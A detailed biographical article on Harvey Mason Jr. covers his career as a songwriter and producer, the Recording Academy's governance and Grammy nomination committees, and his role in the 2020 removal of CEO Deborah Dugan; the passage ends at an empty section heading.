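# Harvey Mason Jr.: from record producer to chief executive of the Recording Academy

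## What a record producer does and how the Recording Academy is run

Harvey Mason Jr. (born 1968) is an American songwriter and record producer who has run the Recording Academy since January 2020. The Academy is the US non-profit membership body of music professionals that awards the Grammys. The trustees elected Mason Chair of the Board of Trustees, the Academy's national governing board. He became Chair on 1 June 2019, and the Academy announced the election five days later (Recording Academy, 2019). On 16 January 2020 the Academy put its President/CEO, Deborah Dugan, on leave, and Mason took over her post on an interim basis. The Academy announced his permanent appointment on 13 May 2021 (Associated Press, *Harvey Mason jr. becomes official CEO of Recording Academy*, 2021), and it took effect on 1 June 2021.

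### The work behind a credit

A songwriter writes the composition, meaning the melody, words and harmony, which any number of singers may later record. A producer directs the making of one recording, from the arrangement to the artist's performance, and decides when it is finished. According to *Ready For GRAMMY Season?*, the Recording Academy's guide to the 2019 season, the Grammy for Song of the Year goes to the songwriters, while Record of the Year honors the artist's performance and the work of the producers, engineers and mixers. The two jobs are harder to separate in modern pop and R&B, where a producer often builds an instrumental track first and a singer or lyricist writes over it, so much of the composition comes from the production work.

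A vocal producer has a narrower job. They work with the singer line by line on pitch, phrasing and tone, record many takes, and assemble the final vocal from the best pieces of each. Someone can be the vocal producer on a hit record without working on the drums or the chords.

A film's executive music producer is usually responsible for all its songs. Much of the work happens before filming, because actors in musicals commonly perform to a recording. This work includes setting each song in a key the actor can manage, fitting the arrangement to the length of the scene, hiring arrangers and musicians, and coaching performers who may not be professional singers.

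All this makes credits hard to interpret. Three people may share the production credit on a single even if the first spent weeks building the track, the second added a drum part in an afternoon and the third spent two days with the singer. A songwriting credit may cover a whole song or one line of it, and the writers negotiate their shares among themselves. When the Academy introduced Mason as its new Chair, it listed a dozen stars who had worked with him, including Whitney Houston, Beyoncé and Elton John. The list is good evidence of his range, but it gives little indication of how much he did on any given record.

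### Members, trustees and the paid staff

The Academy nonetheless uses credits to decide who counts as a musician. In 2019 voting members normally needed a creative or technical credit on at least twelve commercially released tracks. Only voting members, who numbered more than 11,000 by 2021, vote on the Grammys. Managers, publicists and others who work in music without making it can join as professional members. They can enter recordings for an award but cannot vote, and they have only a small role in governing the Academy. Nicholson (2019) notes in *Recording Academy's Diversity & Inclusion Task Force Releases Official Report, Recommendations* that they could fill no more than a fifth of the seats on a chapter's board.

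The Recording Academy has twelve chapters, each covering a city or region, and every member belongs to one. Members elect the governors who make up their chapter's board, and the governors elect the chapter's national trustees. According to *The Recording Academy*, a summary of the bylaws from 2018 by the trade magazine HITS Daily Double, each chapter has at least two trustees, and the national board allots more to chapters with more voting members. The magazine listed seven for Los Angeles and two for Memphis. Trustees serve two-year terms and, after two terms in a row, must stand down for at least one year. Candidates for trustee must already have served two years on a chapter board or as a national officer.

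The trustees and their officers elect the Chair and the other officers by majority vote, and can remove them by a supermajority. Under the job description in the Recording Academy's *National Officers*, the Chair presides over the board, oversees the Academy's policies, including those for the Grammys, and belongs to every standing committee. The Chair also heads the Executive Committee, the small group that acts for the board between meetings. The committee is especially important because the full board has only two regular meetings a year. The current rules give seats on it to the Vice Chair, the Secretary/Treasurer and the Chair Emeritus (a former Chair). According to Mason's Recording Academy biography, he led the committee and sat on all the others during his term as Chair.

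The board appoints the President/CEO, who runs the staff and draws a salary, while governors, trustees and the Chair serve without pay. This arrangement separates the person who manages the Academy from the Chair, who leads the board that hires and fires the President/CEO. Mason held both posts from January 2020 until the end of May 2021, and the Recording Academy emphasized that he did the interim job unpaid.

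According to the Recording Academy (2017), anyone in the music community can propose a change to the awards rules. An Awards & Nominations Committee of voting members reviews the proposals once a year, and the board of trustees votes on them in May.

### From entry to award in 2019

An album released in March 2019, for example, fell within the eligibility period for the January 2020 ceremony, which covered releases from 1 October 2018 to 31 August 2019. To count as an album, it needed either five different tracks and 15 minutes of music, or 30 minutes with any number of tracks. An Academy member or a registered company, such as a record label, had to enter it online during one of two summer windows. The Academy receives more than 20,000 entries a year.

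Staff checked that the album was eligible. Then panels drawn from more than 150 experts sorted the entries into 84 categories. The panels were not supposed to judge quality, but an entry's category can determine whether it wins. In 2014 some people involved in the process tried to move the hip-hop duo Macklemore & Ryan Lewis from rap to pop. Others overruled them, and the duo won three rap Grammys over Kendrick Lamar, a result that even Macklemore criticized.

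The first ballot ran from 25 September to 10 October. Each voting member could vote in the four general categories (Album, Record and Song of the Year, and Best New Artist) and in up to 15 more. The Academy announced the nominees on 20 November, and members voted for the winners between 9 December and 3 January. According to the Recording Academy's *GRAMMY Awards Voting Process*, the accounting firm Deloitte counts the ballots, and the entry with the most votes wins, even without a majority.

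In most categories, the first ballot produced a longlist, from which a nomination review committee, an anonymous panel of experts, chose the nominees. The Academy's guide for members left out this step and mentioned only "craft committees," which pick the nominees in specialist fields such as album packaging and engineering. The review committees' existence was publicly known, since the trade magazine Mix had reported their extension to world music before the 2019 ceremony. But the Academy did not publish its full awards rules until June 2020, as it acknowledged in *Amendments Reflect Academy's Commitment to Drive Positive Change and Transparency*.

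Texas Public Radio (2019) reported that review committees covered about 60 categories at the end of 2019. According to Billboard in March 2021, review committees made the final choice of nominees in 59 categories and craft committees did so in 13. Members' votes decided the nominees in the other 12, four of which were in pop. In six of the craft categories, ordinary voters had no part in the nominations.

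A genre committee received an alphabetical list of the members' top 15 entries, listened to them, discussed them and voted for five. In the general categories, a larger committee cut a list of 20 down to eight. The members' vote totals carried no weight once an entry was on the list. Fekadu (2021), in *In major decision, Grammys cut nomination review committees*, put the genre committees at 13 to 17 people and the general one at 20 or more, while Billboard reported about 15 to 18 and 25 or more.

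The table illustrates the effect with an invented genre category. It lists eight of the fifteen longlisted entries; the other seven would not be nominated under either method.

| Entry (rank on first ballot) | First-ballot votes | Nominee by members' vote alone | Nominee after committee | Final-ballot votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (1st) | 600 | Yes | No | – |
| B (2nd) | 500 | Yes | Yes | 800 |
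| C (3rd) | 400 | Yes | No | – |
| D (4th) | 350 | Yes | Yes | 700 |
| E (5th) | 300 | Yes | No | – |
| F (6th) | 250 | No | Yes | 600 |
| I (9th) | 150 | No | Yes | 650 |
| L (12th) | 90 | No | Yes | 900 |

A was the members' favorite but never reached the final ballot. L, which 90 people had voted for in the autumn, won the Grammy with about a quarter of the final vote. The committee of about fifteen people had removed the likeliest winner before the full membership could vote on it, though it did not choose the winner, and its members each had one vote in the final round like everyone else. According to Billboard, genre committees for the 2021 awards could also replace up to two entries on the longlist with write-ins of their own.

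The Academy often used the committees to correct choices its members had made. It introduced them in 1989 for classical music and then for jazz, because it thought specialists would be less likely than the general membership to reward big names, best-sellers and sentimental favorites. It added them for the general categories in 1995, after critics attacked Album of the Year nominations that included Tony Bennett and the Three Tenors but no hip-hop or alternative act. Rap got its committee three years after the Macklemore result. Some musicians valued the committees as protection for their genre.

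The objection is that the committees worked in secret, so nobody outside them could check their work. In a small field, the experts are also collaborators, friends and business partners of the people they judge, and some in the industry claimed that committee members pushed their own projects. Dugan made similar allegations in January 2020, which Mason rejected, and the trustees voted in April 2021 to end the committees. Outsiders could hardly settle the dispute from the published list of nominees, because an odd set of names might reflect expert taste or a favor to a friend.

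### "Step up" and the task force

Men took most of the prizes at the Academy's January 2018 ceremony. Backstage, Neil Portnow, who had led the Academy since 2002, suggested that women needed to "step up" if they wanted equal recognition. The remark caused an outcry (Nicholson, 2020, *Recording Academy Interim CEO Harvey Mason Jr. Releases Statement*), and Portnow later apologized for his choice of words. In March the Academy convened a task force on diversity and inclusion, led by Tina Tchen, a lawyer who had been Michelle Obama's chief of staff. Its 18 volunteers included the rapper Common, the producer Jimmy Jam and several record company executives.

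Portnow had put the burden on women in music, but the task force examined who was judging the awards. Only 20% of the Academy's voters were women in 2018. Men had made up 74% of the nomination review committees between 2015 and 2017, and 68% of the Board of Trustees since 2012. The figures don't show how men and women voted, so it is unclear whether a more balanced electorate would have chosen different winners. But the imbalance makes it hard to treat the results as a simple measure of women's effort.

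Some of this changed quickly. For the February 2019 awards, 51% of the people on the review committees were women. The Academy also invited 946 people to join in 2018, of whom 200 accepted, and 1,340 in 2019, of whom 743 accepted. But by October 2019 women still made up only 22% of voters, and the board was 65% male. The leadership could appoint committee members, but board seats depended on elections in twelve chapters, and thousands of existing members remained in the electorate.

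The task force also could not order any reforms. HITS Daily Double had pointed out at the start that any reform would need the consent of the board, which the task force wanted to reform too. In November 2019 the trustees agreed to change how they were elected. From 2020, according to HITS Daily Double, the whole membership would choose eight of the 38 trustees from a slate drawn up by a nominating committee, and the chapters would continue to choose the other 30. When the task force published its report on 12 December, the Recording Academy (2019) announced "significant progress" toward 17 of the 18 reforms. This was the Academy's own assessment, and progress may mean anything from a first meeting to a finished rule.

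The exception was ranked-choice voting for the four general categories, which the Academy said it would continue to study. Voters rank the nominees, and if none has a majority of first choices, the last-placed nominee drops out and those ballots pass to each voter's next choice. This repeats until one nominee has a majority. In the invented category above, F would drop out first. If 400 of its 600 supporters had ranked B second and the other 200 had ranked L second, B would overtake L by 1,200 votes to 1,100, and the count would continue because neither had a majority. This system would prevent a nominee with a devoted minority from winning just because everyone else had split their votes.

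Portnow had left by the time the report came out. He had announced in 2018 that he would leave when his contract ended on 31 July 2019, and the board chose Dugan, a former music and publishing executive who was then running the charity (RED), to replace him. She became the first woman to lead the Academy when she started on 1 August, two months after Mason became Chair of the board she reported to.

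## His work as a songwriter and producer, on records and in film

### From Mason Sr.'s sessions to a $2,500 remix

Mason grew up in recording studios. His mother played the trombone and his father, Harvey Mason Sr., played the drums, and soon after his birth they moved from Boston to Los Angeles to work as studio musicians. Mason Sr. became a noted jazz drummer who recorded with Quincy Jones, Carole King and Herbie Hancock, and he took his son along. Mason told the Recording Academy that he used to sleep under the mixing console, and told Mix that he spent his summer vacations in studios.

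He also learned early how songs earn money. According to Mix's *The Incomparable Harvey Mason, Jr* (2022), Mason Sr. took one of the boy's tunes to the jazz saxophonist Grover Washington Jr., who recorded it as "Love Makes It Better." Mason told Brunswick Review (2025) that his parents let him buy one thing with the royalties, and he chose a model airplane. Profiles give his age at the time as eight, nine or ten, and Mason himself has said nine. The song dates from 1976, the year he turned eight, so eight is probably right.

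Mason played basketball on a scholarship at the University of Arizona from 1986 to 1990. In 1988 the team reached the Final Four, the semifinals of the national college championship. His teammates Steve Kerr and Sean Elliott went on to the NBA, but knee injuries and several operations ended Mason's hopes of joining them. He kept writing songs while he was on the team and, according to Glickman's *Harvey in the Mix*, co-wrote a university fight song, "Wild About the Cats."

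After college he wrote jingles in Tucson for brake shops, burger restaurants and fitness clubs. He spent the money on microphones and other recording equipment, which made his own songs sound better, and on trips to Los Angeles to play them to record companies. He was especially persistent with Guy Abrahams, a Motown executive who looked for new songs and artists. Mason sent letters to his home and office, threw cassettes over his fence and finally waited outside Motown until Abrahams asked him in. The meeting led to a remix of "Get Me Off" by the jazz-funk duo Impromp2. Mason told Rated R&B that the $2,500 check, which he cashed in 1995, was his first as a professional producer. Although his father was a well-known session drummer, Mason was about 27 before he got this start.

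### The Jerkins years

His real break was "Truthfully," a song he had written that reached the R&B singer Brandy. Rodney Jerkins, a producer known as Darkchild who was nine years younger than Mason, was overseeing her album *Never Say Never* (1998). Jerkins liked the song and asked Mason to co-produce it. Mason told the R&B website YouKnowIGotSoul that a week after they finished, Jerkins invited him to work on Whitney Houston's next album, and the two worked together constantly for two years.

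Mason did not write or produce all of the hits that Jerkins's team made in this period. He told Mix that "we" made records with Destiny's Child, Toni Braxton and Houston and had a run of number ones, which is a fair description of the team. But he neither wrote nor produced its best-known song for Destiny's Child, "Say My Name" (1999). Jerkins produced it and wrote it with his brother Fred, LaShawn Daniels and the group's four members. Jerkins also produced Houston's "It's Not Right but It's Okay," and Mason has no writing credit on that either. Any contribution he made to these two records was as a member of the team.

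The Recording Academy's *All Grammy Awards and Nominations for Harvey Mason jr* lists Mason as one of the four writers of Braxton's "He Wasn't Man Enough" (2000), with the Jerkins brothers and Daniels.

Profiles also regularly mention Michael Jackson's *Invincible* (2001). MusicBrainz, a database of recordings, lists Mason as an editor on three of the album's sixteen tracks: "Break of Dawn," "You Rock My World" and "Privacy." It gives detailed credits for fifteen of the tracks and doesn't list him as a writer or producer on any of them. Its credits for another track, "Heartbreaker," match those on Jackson's official website, which is some reason to trust the rest.

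An editor cuts and joins recorded takes on a computer, a job that overlaps with vocal production. Mason may therefore have done skilled work on Jackson's voice, but the credit alone doesn't prove it. He told Brunswick Review that much of what he learned on the album shaped his career. He seems to have still been learning the trade, alongside very accomplished colleagues.

### The Underdogs

Damon Thomas, a keyboard player and songwriter, had worked for the producer Kenneth "Babyface" Edmonds. He tried working with Jerkins's team while Mason was there, but it didn't suit him. After Mason left too, the two began writing together, and their first song was "I Like Them Girls." Several artists wanted it. When the R&B singer Tyrese recorded it, the pair had no name or bank account and needed both quickly to be paid. They called themselves the Underdogs because, as Mason told YouKnowIGotSoul (2020),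 they had come out from under two very successful production companies. The song, which they wrote and produced, reached number 15 on Billboard's R&B/Hip-Hop Airplay chart in June 2001.

Thomas told Mix in 2007 that he and Mason both played, wrote and did everything else. Mason described Thomas as wilder and more adventurous, both musically and in business, and himself as the conservative one. Neither had the final say. One would do something and the other would counter it until they had a record.

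Mason and Thomas started in a house in the Los Angeles suburbs with recording equipment in every room. After two years they moved to a Hollywood building that Babyface owned, where they fitted out a whole floor. By 2007 this studio, the Underlab, had eight rooms and four engineers. All the rooms used the same software, and the main mixing desk could call up work from any of the other seven rooms and restore its settings at the push of a button. Mason could record a singer in one room while Thomas built a track in another and someone else added instruments in a third.

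They needed the space because, at their busiest, they had to produce ten songs a week for different artists. That was too much for two people, so they brought in other writers, among them Eric Dawkins, Steve Russell, the singer Tank and later James Fauntleroy, who had little professional experience when they signed him. Mason said that renting studios for so many people would have cost too much. The partners also set up a publishing company, which gave them a share in the songs of the writers they signed, and a record label with the veteran executive Clive Davis.

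The songs usually began with the instrumental track. Tank started the track for Omarion's "O," and Mason and Thomas developed it and finished the words. Tyrese's "How You Gonna Act Like That" began with an idea for a story, a man's reply to a woman who has mistreated him, and Dawkins was heavily involved in the writing. For "Still on My Brain," on Justin Timberlake's *Justified* (2002), Mason and Thomas tried out chords at a piano, Timberlake began to sing, and the three wrote the song on the spot. The Underdogs helped write and produce all three songs.

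"No Air" (2008), a duet by Jordin Sparks and Chris Brown, is probably Mason and Thomas's best-known record. They produced it and wrote it with Fauntleroy and others from their circle. It peaked at number three on the Billboard Hot 100, the main US singles chart, though the promotional biography published with Mason's *What's The Job Of An Executive Music Producer On A Movie?* (2016) calls it a number one hit.

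The partners separated around this time. Mason founded Harvey Mason Media in 2008 for his record production, film work and publishing, and produced on his own for about three years. In 2011 an executive working on Chris Brown's album *F.A.M.E.* suggested a reunion. The Underdogs wrote and produced "Up 2 You" for that album and "Turn Up the Music" for Brown's next one. They continued to work together until about 2016.

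### How he works with singers

Mason takes particular pride in vocal production. He told the Recording Academy that it means getting "the right emotion and the right response from the artist" on each line of a song.

Mason says much of the work happens before anyone sings. The Underdogs preferred to write for a particular singer, so they would talk to the singer about their life and career, listen to their earlier records, and look for a song that suited them but nobody else would have written. They felt that Marques Houston's earlier records hadn't shown what he could do, so they wrote "Naked" to have him sing in falsetto. By contrast, when Mason and Tricky Stewart produced Whitney Houston's 2009 song "I Look to You", Mason wanted to give listeners the singer they remembered.

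The Underdogs recorded about 95% of voices with a Sony C800G microphone. Mason liked its clear high end and the way its recordings "stack." Stacking means recording a part several times and layering the takes, which produces the thick harmonies common in R&B of the period.

The rest of a producer's job seems to be largely giving singers confidence. Mason told Brunswick Review that he had worked with "some of the biggest divas" and wanted each of them to leave feeling that they had never sounded so good or been so comfortable in the booth. Here Mason is describing his own strengths. But he also says that Clive Davis repeatedly hired him to work with major singers, and other people have described what his sessions on *Dreamgirls* were like.

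### *Dreamgirls*

*Dreamgirls* is a 1981 Broadway musical about a 1960s girl group resembling the Supremes. Bill Condon, who directed the 2006 film, first met the Underdogs when he was looking for people to write new songs for the film. They didn't know the show's music well, and nothing came of the meeting. A year later Condon and his music supervisors returned to offer them a different job, remaking the existing score. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Motown* (2007), the songs had to appeal to young listeners without alienating fans of the stage show or losing the sound of the period.

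The Underdogs experimented with synthesizers and electronic processing but relied mainly on live instruments, which kept the songs close to Motown. They changed the drums and bass most. Thomas said that young listeners wanted the sound of the 808, a drum machine with a very deep bass that is common in modern hip-hop and R&B. So the producers gave the songs sharper snares, bigger kick drums and much more bass than a record from the 1960s or 1970s would have had. Mike Minkler, who mixed the film's dialogue and music, told Mix that the drum tracks and bass lines changed over several stages.

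The work took 15 months and produced 61 pieces of music. Randy Spendlove, one of the music supervisors, compared it to making four or five albums at once, with four or five studios running at any moment. He recalled guitarists in one room, Eddie Murphy singing in another, and Mason recording the actress Anika Noni Rose while Thomas added keyboards. Mason found it difficult that the studio executives, the cast and the choreographer all had opinions, and in the end he and Thomas followed Condon. Condon had also made their job easier by finding a reason for every song, such as a concert, a rehearsal or a writing session, so they did not have to make it believable that a man walking down the street would burst into song.

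Several of the actors developed their characters while recording the songs, before they filmed anything. Murphy arrived unsure how the sessions would work. To break the ice, he sang as Stevie Wonder and the donkey from *Shrek*, then tried James Brown. Thomas said that Murphy blended these voices into Jimmy Early, the soul singer he plays. Jennifer Hudson recorded her big number, "And I Am Telling You I'm Not Going," last, and Spendlove remembered tears running down her face as she sang. Spendlove and Thomas told these stories days before the Oscars, when everyone involved had reason to praise the performances. Still, Murphy and Hudson both won Golden Globes for these roles, in which singing plays a large part.

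The soundtrack reached number one on the US album chart in January 2007, the first from a movie musical to do so since *Grease* in 1978. Its weekly sales were the lowest of any number one album since Nielsen SoundScan began counting in 1991, so the chart position overstates its popularity. The Broadcast Film Critics Association named it the year's best soundtrack and "Listen," Beyoncé's solo number, the best song. Those awards are better evidence of how well the music served the film than of what music critics thought of the album.

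Three of the five songs nominated for that year's Oscar came from *Dreamgirls*. Disney's *Beauty and the Beast* and *The Lion King* had each done the same in the 1990s, although Mason's promotional biography presents the *Dreamgirls* nominations as a first. The nominations went to the songwriters. Beyoncé wrote "Listen" with Scott Cutler, Anne Preven and Henry Krieger, who composed the stage show. Andscape's description of Mason as responsible for the song can only refer to its production, which he shared.

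### A specialty in musical films

Mason told Mix that *Dreamgirls* had been an eye-opener and that he saw a way for his company to do more than make records. He looked for films and shows in which people sing or perform, where he could use what he knew about getting a performance out of someone, and mostly did not write background scores. His other selling point was a current sound. In American Songwriter's *Recording Academy Chairman Harvey Mason, Jr Shares His Plan For the Future*, he said that clients hired him to connect film and television with what people hear on Spotify.

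*Pitch Perfect* (2012), a comedy about college a cappella groups, suited him especially well because almost the whole job was vocal production. In a cappella, voices perform every part, even the bass and drums. The Underdogs produced the vocals, and Mason also worked on both sequels. For *Straight Outta Compton* (2015), about the rap group N.W.A, he arranged and produced new versions of the group's music, which much of the audience already knew by heart.

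Mason was the executive music producer of the animated film *Sing* (2016), which used more than 50 songs and a cast that included actors not known for singing. In an interview published by the Baltimore radio station WEAA, *Actors Take On Expanded Vocal Duties In Movie 'Sing'*, he said he made sure each song was in the right key, got the energy right and gave small notes. He said Scarlett Johansson kept trying until she got it right.

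He also produced the music for two live television musicals on NBC, *The Wiz Live!* (2015) and *Jesus Christ Superstar Live in Concert* (2018). A producer cannot assemble a live vocal from the best of many takes, so more depends on preparing the singers. The Underdogs wrote "The Living Proof" with Mary J. Blige for *The Help* (2011), and the song earned a Golden Globe nomination. According to his promotional biography, Mason was the last producer to work with Whitney Houston, on two songs for *Sparkle* (2012).

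Mason continued this work after he took over the Academy in 2020. Larki (2021) reported that he received two Emmy nominations for the television series *Zoey's Extraordinary Playlist*, one for music direction and one for "Crimson Love," the show's first original song. For *Respect* (2021), a film about Aretha Franklin, Jennifer Hudson re-recorded Franklin's songs instead of miming to the originals. Mason faced much the same problem as on *Dreamgirls*. He told YouKnowIGotSoul that audiences now expect big bass and sharp high frequencies, which 1960s recordings lack, and that he wanted to provide them without spoiling the classics.

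His title on *Respect* is less clear. *Mix*'s interviewer called him the film's executive music producer, but *Mix* elsewhere gives that title to Stephen Bray. Mason said that he produced the film. He had earlier produced and scored *More Than a Game* (2008), a documentary about LeBron James's high school basketball team.

He has also built a studio complex for this kind of work in Burbank, near Los Angeles. One of its two buildings is the former Evergreen Stage, where he ran around as a child during his father's sessions. It has a room where about 70 musicians can record film music. Andrew Hey and Sam Ramirez, who have worked with him for years, usually engineer his vocal productions. He brought Laurence Anslow from London to run the orchestral sessions.

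A Milken Institute biography lists *Bob Marley: One Love* and the *Sing* sequels among Mason's more recent film credits. He also produced music for *Michael*, Antoine Fuqua's film about Michael Jackson, though it is unclear how much of the music he was responsible for.

### Five Grammy nominations and no wins

Mason told Glickman that when he was starting out, his only concern was how to win a Grammy, which he thought of as music's "championship trophy." He has not won one. The Academy's website lists five nominations:

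| Year | Category | Nominated work | Mason's part in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Best R&B Song | "He Wasn't Man Enough" (Toni Braxton) | One of four writers |
| 2004 | Album of the Year | *Justified* (Justin Timberlake) | Co-wrote and co-produced "Still on My Brain" |
| 2008 | Best Compilation Soundtrack | *Dreamgirls* | Produced the music with Damon Thomas |
| 2016 | Best Compilation Soundtrack | *Pitch Perfect 2* | Produced the music as part of the Underdogs |
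| 2019 | Best Musical Theater Album | *Jesus Christ Superstar Live in Concert* | Produced the music |

Several profiles nevertheless call him a six-time Grammy winner, including the University of Arizona's notable alumni page, *Harvey Mason Jr*, and a Tucson newspaper item, *Ex-Cat Mason has impressive music career*. The host of the *Sing* interview also introduced him that way. The source of the number is unclear. The Recording Academy's *Harvey Mason jr* lists zero wins, and the Academy is unlikely to undercount its own chief executive's awards.

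## From trustee to interim chief executive: the removal of Deborah Dugan

### From member to Chair

During the 2021 Grammys broadcast, Mason admitted that he had joined the Academy to vote for himself. He had told Glickman in late 2019 that he joined because he wanted to vote in the elections and win a Grammy.

Mason won a seat on the board of the Los Angeles chapter in 2007, according to Mix, and Aswad (2020) in Variety also dates his board membership to that year. Wikipedia says he was elected a national trustee in 2009, but this is less certain, since Mix mentions only "a variety of national positions" after 2007. He also co-chaired the National Advocacy Committee, which sets the Academy's lobbying priorities. The Academy has dated this role both to 2016 and to the year before he became Chair, so he may have held it for several years.

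Much of the lobbying concerned songwriters' royalties. Two organizations, ASCAP and BMI, collect most of the money that US radio stations, streaming services and venues pay songwriters for playing their songs in public. Because they control so much music, antitrust settlements known as consent decrees limit how they license it, and a court can set the price if they cannot agree on one with a customer. In 2014 Mason signed a letter asking the Department of Justice to review the decrees. The signatories argued that the decrees kept ASCAP and BMI from adapting to a fast-changing market, and that songwriters could not make a secure living unless digital services paid them fairly.

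The Academy also campaigned for the Music Modernization Act, which Congress passed in 2018. The law set up a central body to license songs to streaming services and pay royalties to songwriters and publishers. Mason told the Recording Academy (2019) that streaming had reduced his own royalties but let him release music faster.

His other advocacy included visiting the Federal Communications Commission to argue for protecting the wireless microphones that musicians use, moderating a discussion with a California congressman, and playing the piano for members of Congress at the Academy's 2013 holiday reception. These details come from a Recording Academy tribute to its own chief executive, which does not establish how much he influenced the campaigns he joined.

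Mason told Glickman that he ran for Chair because he thought the job should go to someone still making contemporary music. After he won, he kept working in the studio almost every day and spent a few hours a day on phone calls about Academy business.

### How the partnership broke down

Dugan started work on 1 August 2019, and for several months she and Mason presented themselves as allies. After the nominations came out on 20 November, he told Glickman that Dugan was "incredibly thoughtful" and that they were "a really good pair."

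Mason later wrote that the Executive Committee, which he headed, had learned that same month of complaints that Dugan had created an abusive workplace. He may have spoken to Glickman before he heard about the complaints, or he may have chosen not to mention them. Either way, the interview is weak evidence of how well he and Dugan were getting along.

According to HITS Daily Double (2020), Mason told Dugan on 9 December that the Executive Committee had taken away her power to hire and fire staff. That month, a lawyer for Claudine Little, the Academy's director of administration, wrote to the Academy accusing Dugan of "abusive and bullying" behavior, which Dugan denied.

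On 22 December Dugan emailed the head of human resources. Billboard's *Grammy Chief Deborah Dugan's Shocking Memo to Recording Academy HR Director* published the text. She wrote that the Academy's outside lawyers also represented members of the Executive Committee, and that the committee had voted in November to raise those lawyers' fees over objections from her and the chief financial officer. She said board members had approved large payments to themselves and that the nomination review process had "irregularities and conflicts." She had also turned down a request to pay Portnow a $750,000 consulting fee. She did not name Mason, but she accused the Executive Committee, which he led, of encouraging Little's complaint in order to obstruct her.

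The order of these events became part of the dispute. Mason wrote in January that Dugan had made allegations "for the first time" only after the staff complaints against her. Her email refers to the letter from Little's lawyer, so her written complaint came after that letter. But she wrote that she had already told the Executive Committee about her concerns over nominations, and her lawyers later said she had raised such problems throughout her time at the Academy.

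The Academy also said she had told human resources "not to take any action." She had actually asked for no action "at this time" and explained that she wanted the events on record. The shortened quotation makes her seem less serious about the complaint than she was.

### Why the board put her on leave

Mason announced Dugan's leave and his own interim appointment on 16 January 2020, ten days before the Grammys. Nicholson (2020) published his memo to members in *Recording Academy CEO Deborah Dugan Placed On "Administrative Leave"*. Mason wrote that the board had acted because of "serious concerns that recently came to their attention" and had hired two independent investigators. He gave no details, citing employees' privacy. The Academy told the press that the concerns included a formal allegation of misconduct by "a senior female member" of its team.

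Dugan gave her version on 21 January in a charge to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that handles complaints of workplace discrimination. The charge, which Deadline's *Ousted Recording Academy Chief Deborah Dugan Files Sexual Harassment & Gender Bias* (2020) quoted at length, contains allegations, not findings. She said that after her December email she told the Academy she intended to bring legal claims, and that the two sides nearly settled before the Academy backed out. On 16 January, she said, Mason brought her a new offer and gave her one hour to accept it. When she did not, the board put her on leave.

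Dugan called this retaliation, which in employment law means punishing someone for complaining about discrimination. Her main evidence was the timing, since the board had known about Little's complaint for more than a month and had not suspended her over it. She also objected to the description of her accuser as senior, because Little had been Portnow's executive assistant. But Little's title was director of administration, and Dugan had used both descriptions in her own email.

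Mason had already given a fuller account in a letter to members on 20 January, which the Recording Academy published. He wrote that the staff complaints came before Dugan's allegations. According to his letter, her lawyer then told the Executive Committee that she would "withdraw" the allegations and resign if the Academy paid her "millions of dollars," and she was placed on leave after that. On 21 January, the Academy said it had put her on leave "only after" she offered to step down and demanded $22 million.

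By the Academy's own account, the board suspended Dugan after talks about money, not when it learned of the staff complaints, and its first announcement left out the talks. This supports her on one point, but it doesn't prove retaliation. A board could reasonably decide that a chief executive who was under investigation and negotiating her exit should not run the staff in the week before the Grammys. The committee had also restricted her powers two weeks before she emailed human resources, so the email cannot have started the trouble. But if she had been raising the same concerns informally since the summer, the restriction might have been a response to them.

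The one-hour deadline is the most specific allegation about Mason's own conduct, and he did not address it in his letters to members. The Executive Committee later confirmed that settlement talks took place but did not mention the deadline.

Dugan's charge also covered matters that did not directly involve Mason. She accused the Academy's general counsel, Joel Katz, of sexually harassing her and said she had learned of a rape allegation against Portnow; both men denied the accusations. She also complained that the Academy paid her less than her male predecessors. *Grammys CEO says she was ousted after reporting sexual harassment and gender discrimination* (Dalton, 2020) puts Portnow's 2016 pay at $1.74 million, but by then he had been in the job for 14 years.

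### Who asked whom for money

The Academy told Billboard that Dugan asked for $22 million on 10 January, six days before her leave began. Billboard's *Former Grammys Chief Deborah Dugan Files New Charges Against Recording Academy* (2020) also cited sources who said her contract ran for three years at just under $1 million a year, plus bonuses. The $22 million would therefore have been more than seven times her total base salary under the contract.

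Dugan's lawyers said instead that the Academy offered her millions on the morning of 16 January to drop her claims and leave. According to Billboard's sources, the Academy had countered her request with a multimillion-dollar offer that was much lower than $22 million, and she turned it down. The Executive Committee said in March that it had negotiated at her request, after she said she wanted the Academy to buy out her contract. Both sides therefore seem to have proposed large payments, but they disagreed about who began the talks and whether her request was legitimate.

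Dugan denied extortion. In her charge she called Mason's letter of 20 January "false, retaliatory and defamatory" and said he had written it to damage her reputation before she could file. She also alleged that he was calling artists and their representatives, including John Legend's manager, to tell them she had tried to extort $22 million.

Mason's letter accused Dugan's side of running a press campaign "for personal gain," and a reader could easily have taken it as describing a threat, though it did not contain the word "extortion" or the $22 million figure. People with legal claims routinely offer to drop them in return for money, and a very high opening demand isn't extortion in itself. Whether this demand was extortion depends largely on what Dugan's lawyer said, and Mason quoted only the word "withdraw."

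He did not respond directly to the defamation claim. His closest response was a February memo to the Academy's elected leaders, which HITS Daily Double published. He wrote that once the Academy could share all the facts, people would understand that "all our actions have been appropriate." The EEOC could not have settled the question, since it deals with discrimination and retaliation, not defamation.

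### Mason's defense of the voting

Dugan's charge threatened the Grammys as well as the people running them. She alleged that board members used the nomination review committees to promote artists they had relationships with. According to MusicRow's *Deborah Dugan Files Complaint Against Recording Academy; Portnow Responds*, she also said that 30 artists the membership had not selected were added to that year's list of possible nominees.

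Days before the ceremony, Mason told members in *Message Regarding Nomination Process* that the conflict-of-interest rules allowed "no exceptions." Committee members who were up for an award had to leave the room while the others listened, talked and voted. He wrote that the Academy kept committee members' names secret to protect them from lobbying. In February, he said Dugan's claim that the awards were "rigged" was "utterly false," according to Kings of A&R's *Recording Academy President Says Grammys Aren't Rigged* (2020).

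Some of his defense was too sweeping. He wrote that the Academy had "always been transparent" about the process and had put it on its website, but the Academy did not publish its full awards rules until that June. He had also told Glickman that no committee decided whom the members voted on. In most categories, a committee did decide who was on the final ballot, though he was right that no committee picked the winners.

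On the morning of the ceremony, 26 January, Mason issued another statement. He complained of "untruths being spread" about the Academy but accepted that the Academy had alienated some artists through a lack of diversity. He promised five measures, including hiring a diversity officer within 90 days. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Recording Academy proposes new diversity initiatives after outcry over Dugan allegations* (2020), Dugan's lawyer Douglas Wigdor called the statement "all smoke and mirrors." Wigdor wanted the board to remove Mason as Chair, reinstate Dugan and suspend the review committees.

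### The dismissal and the investigations

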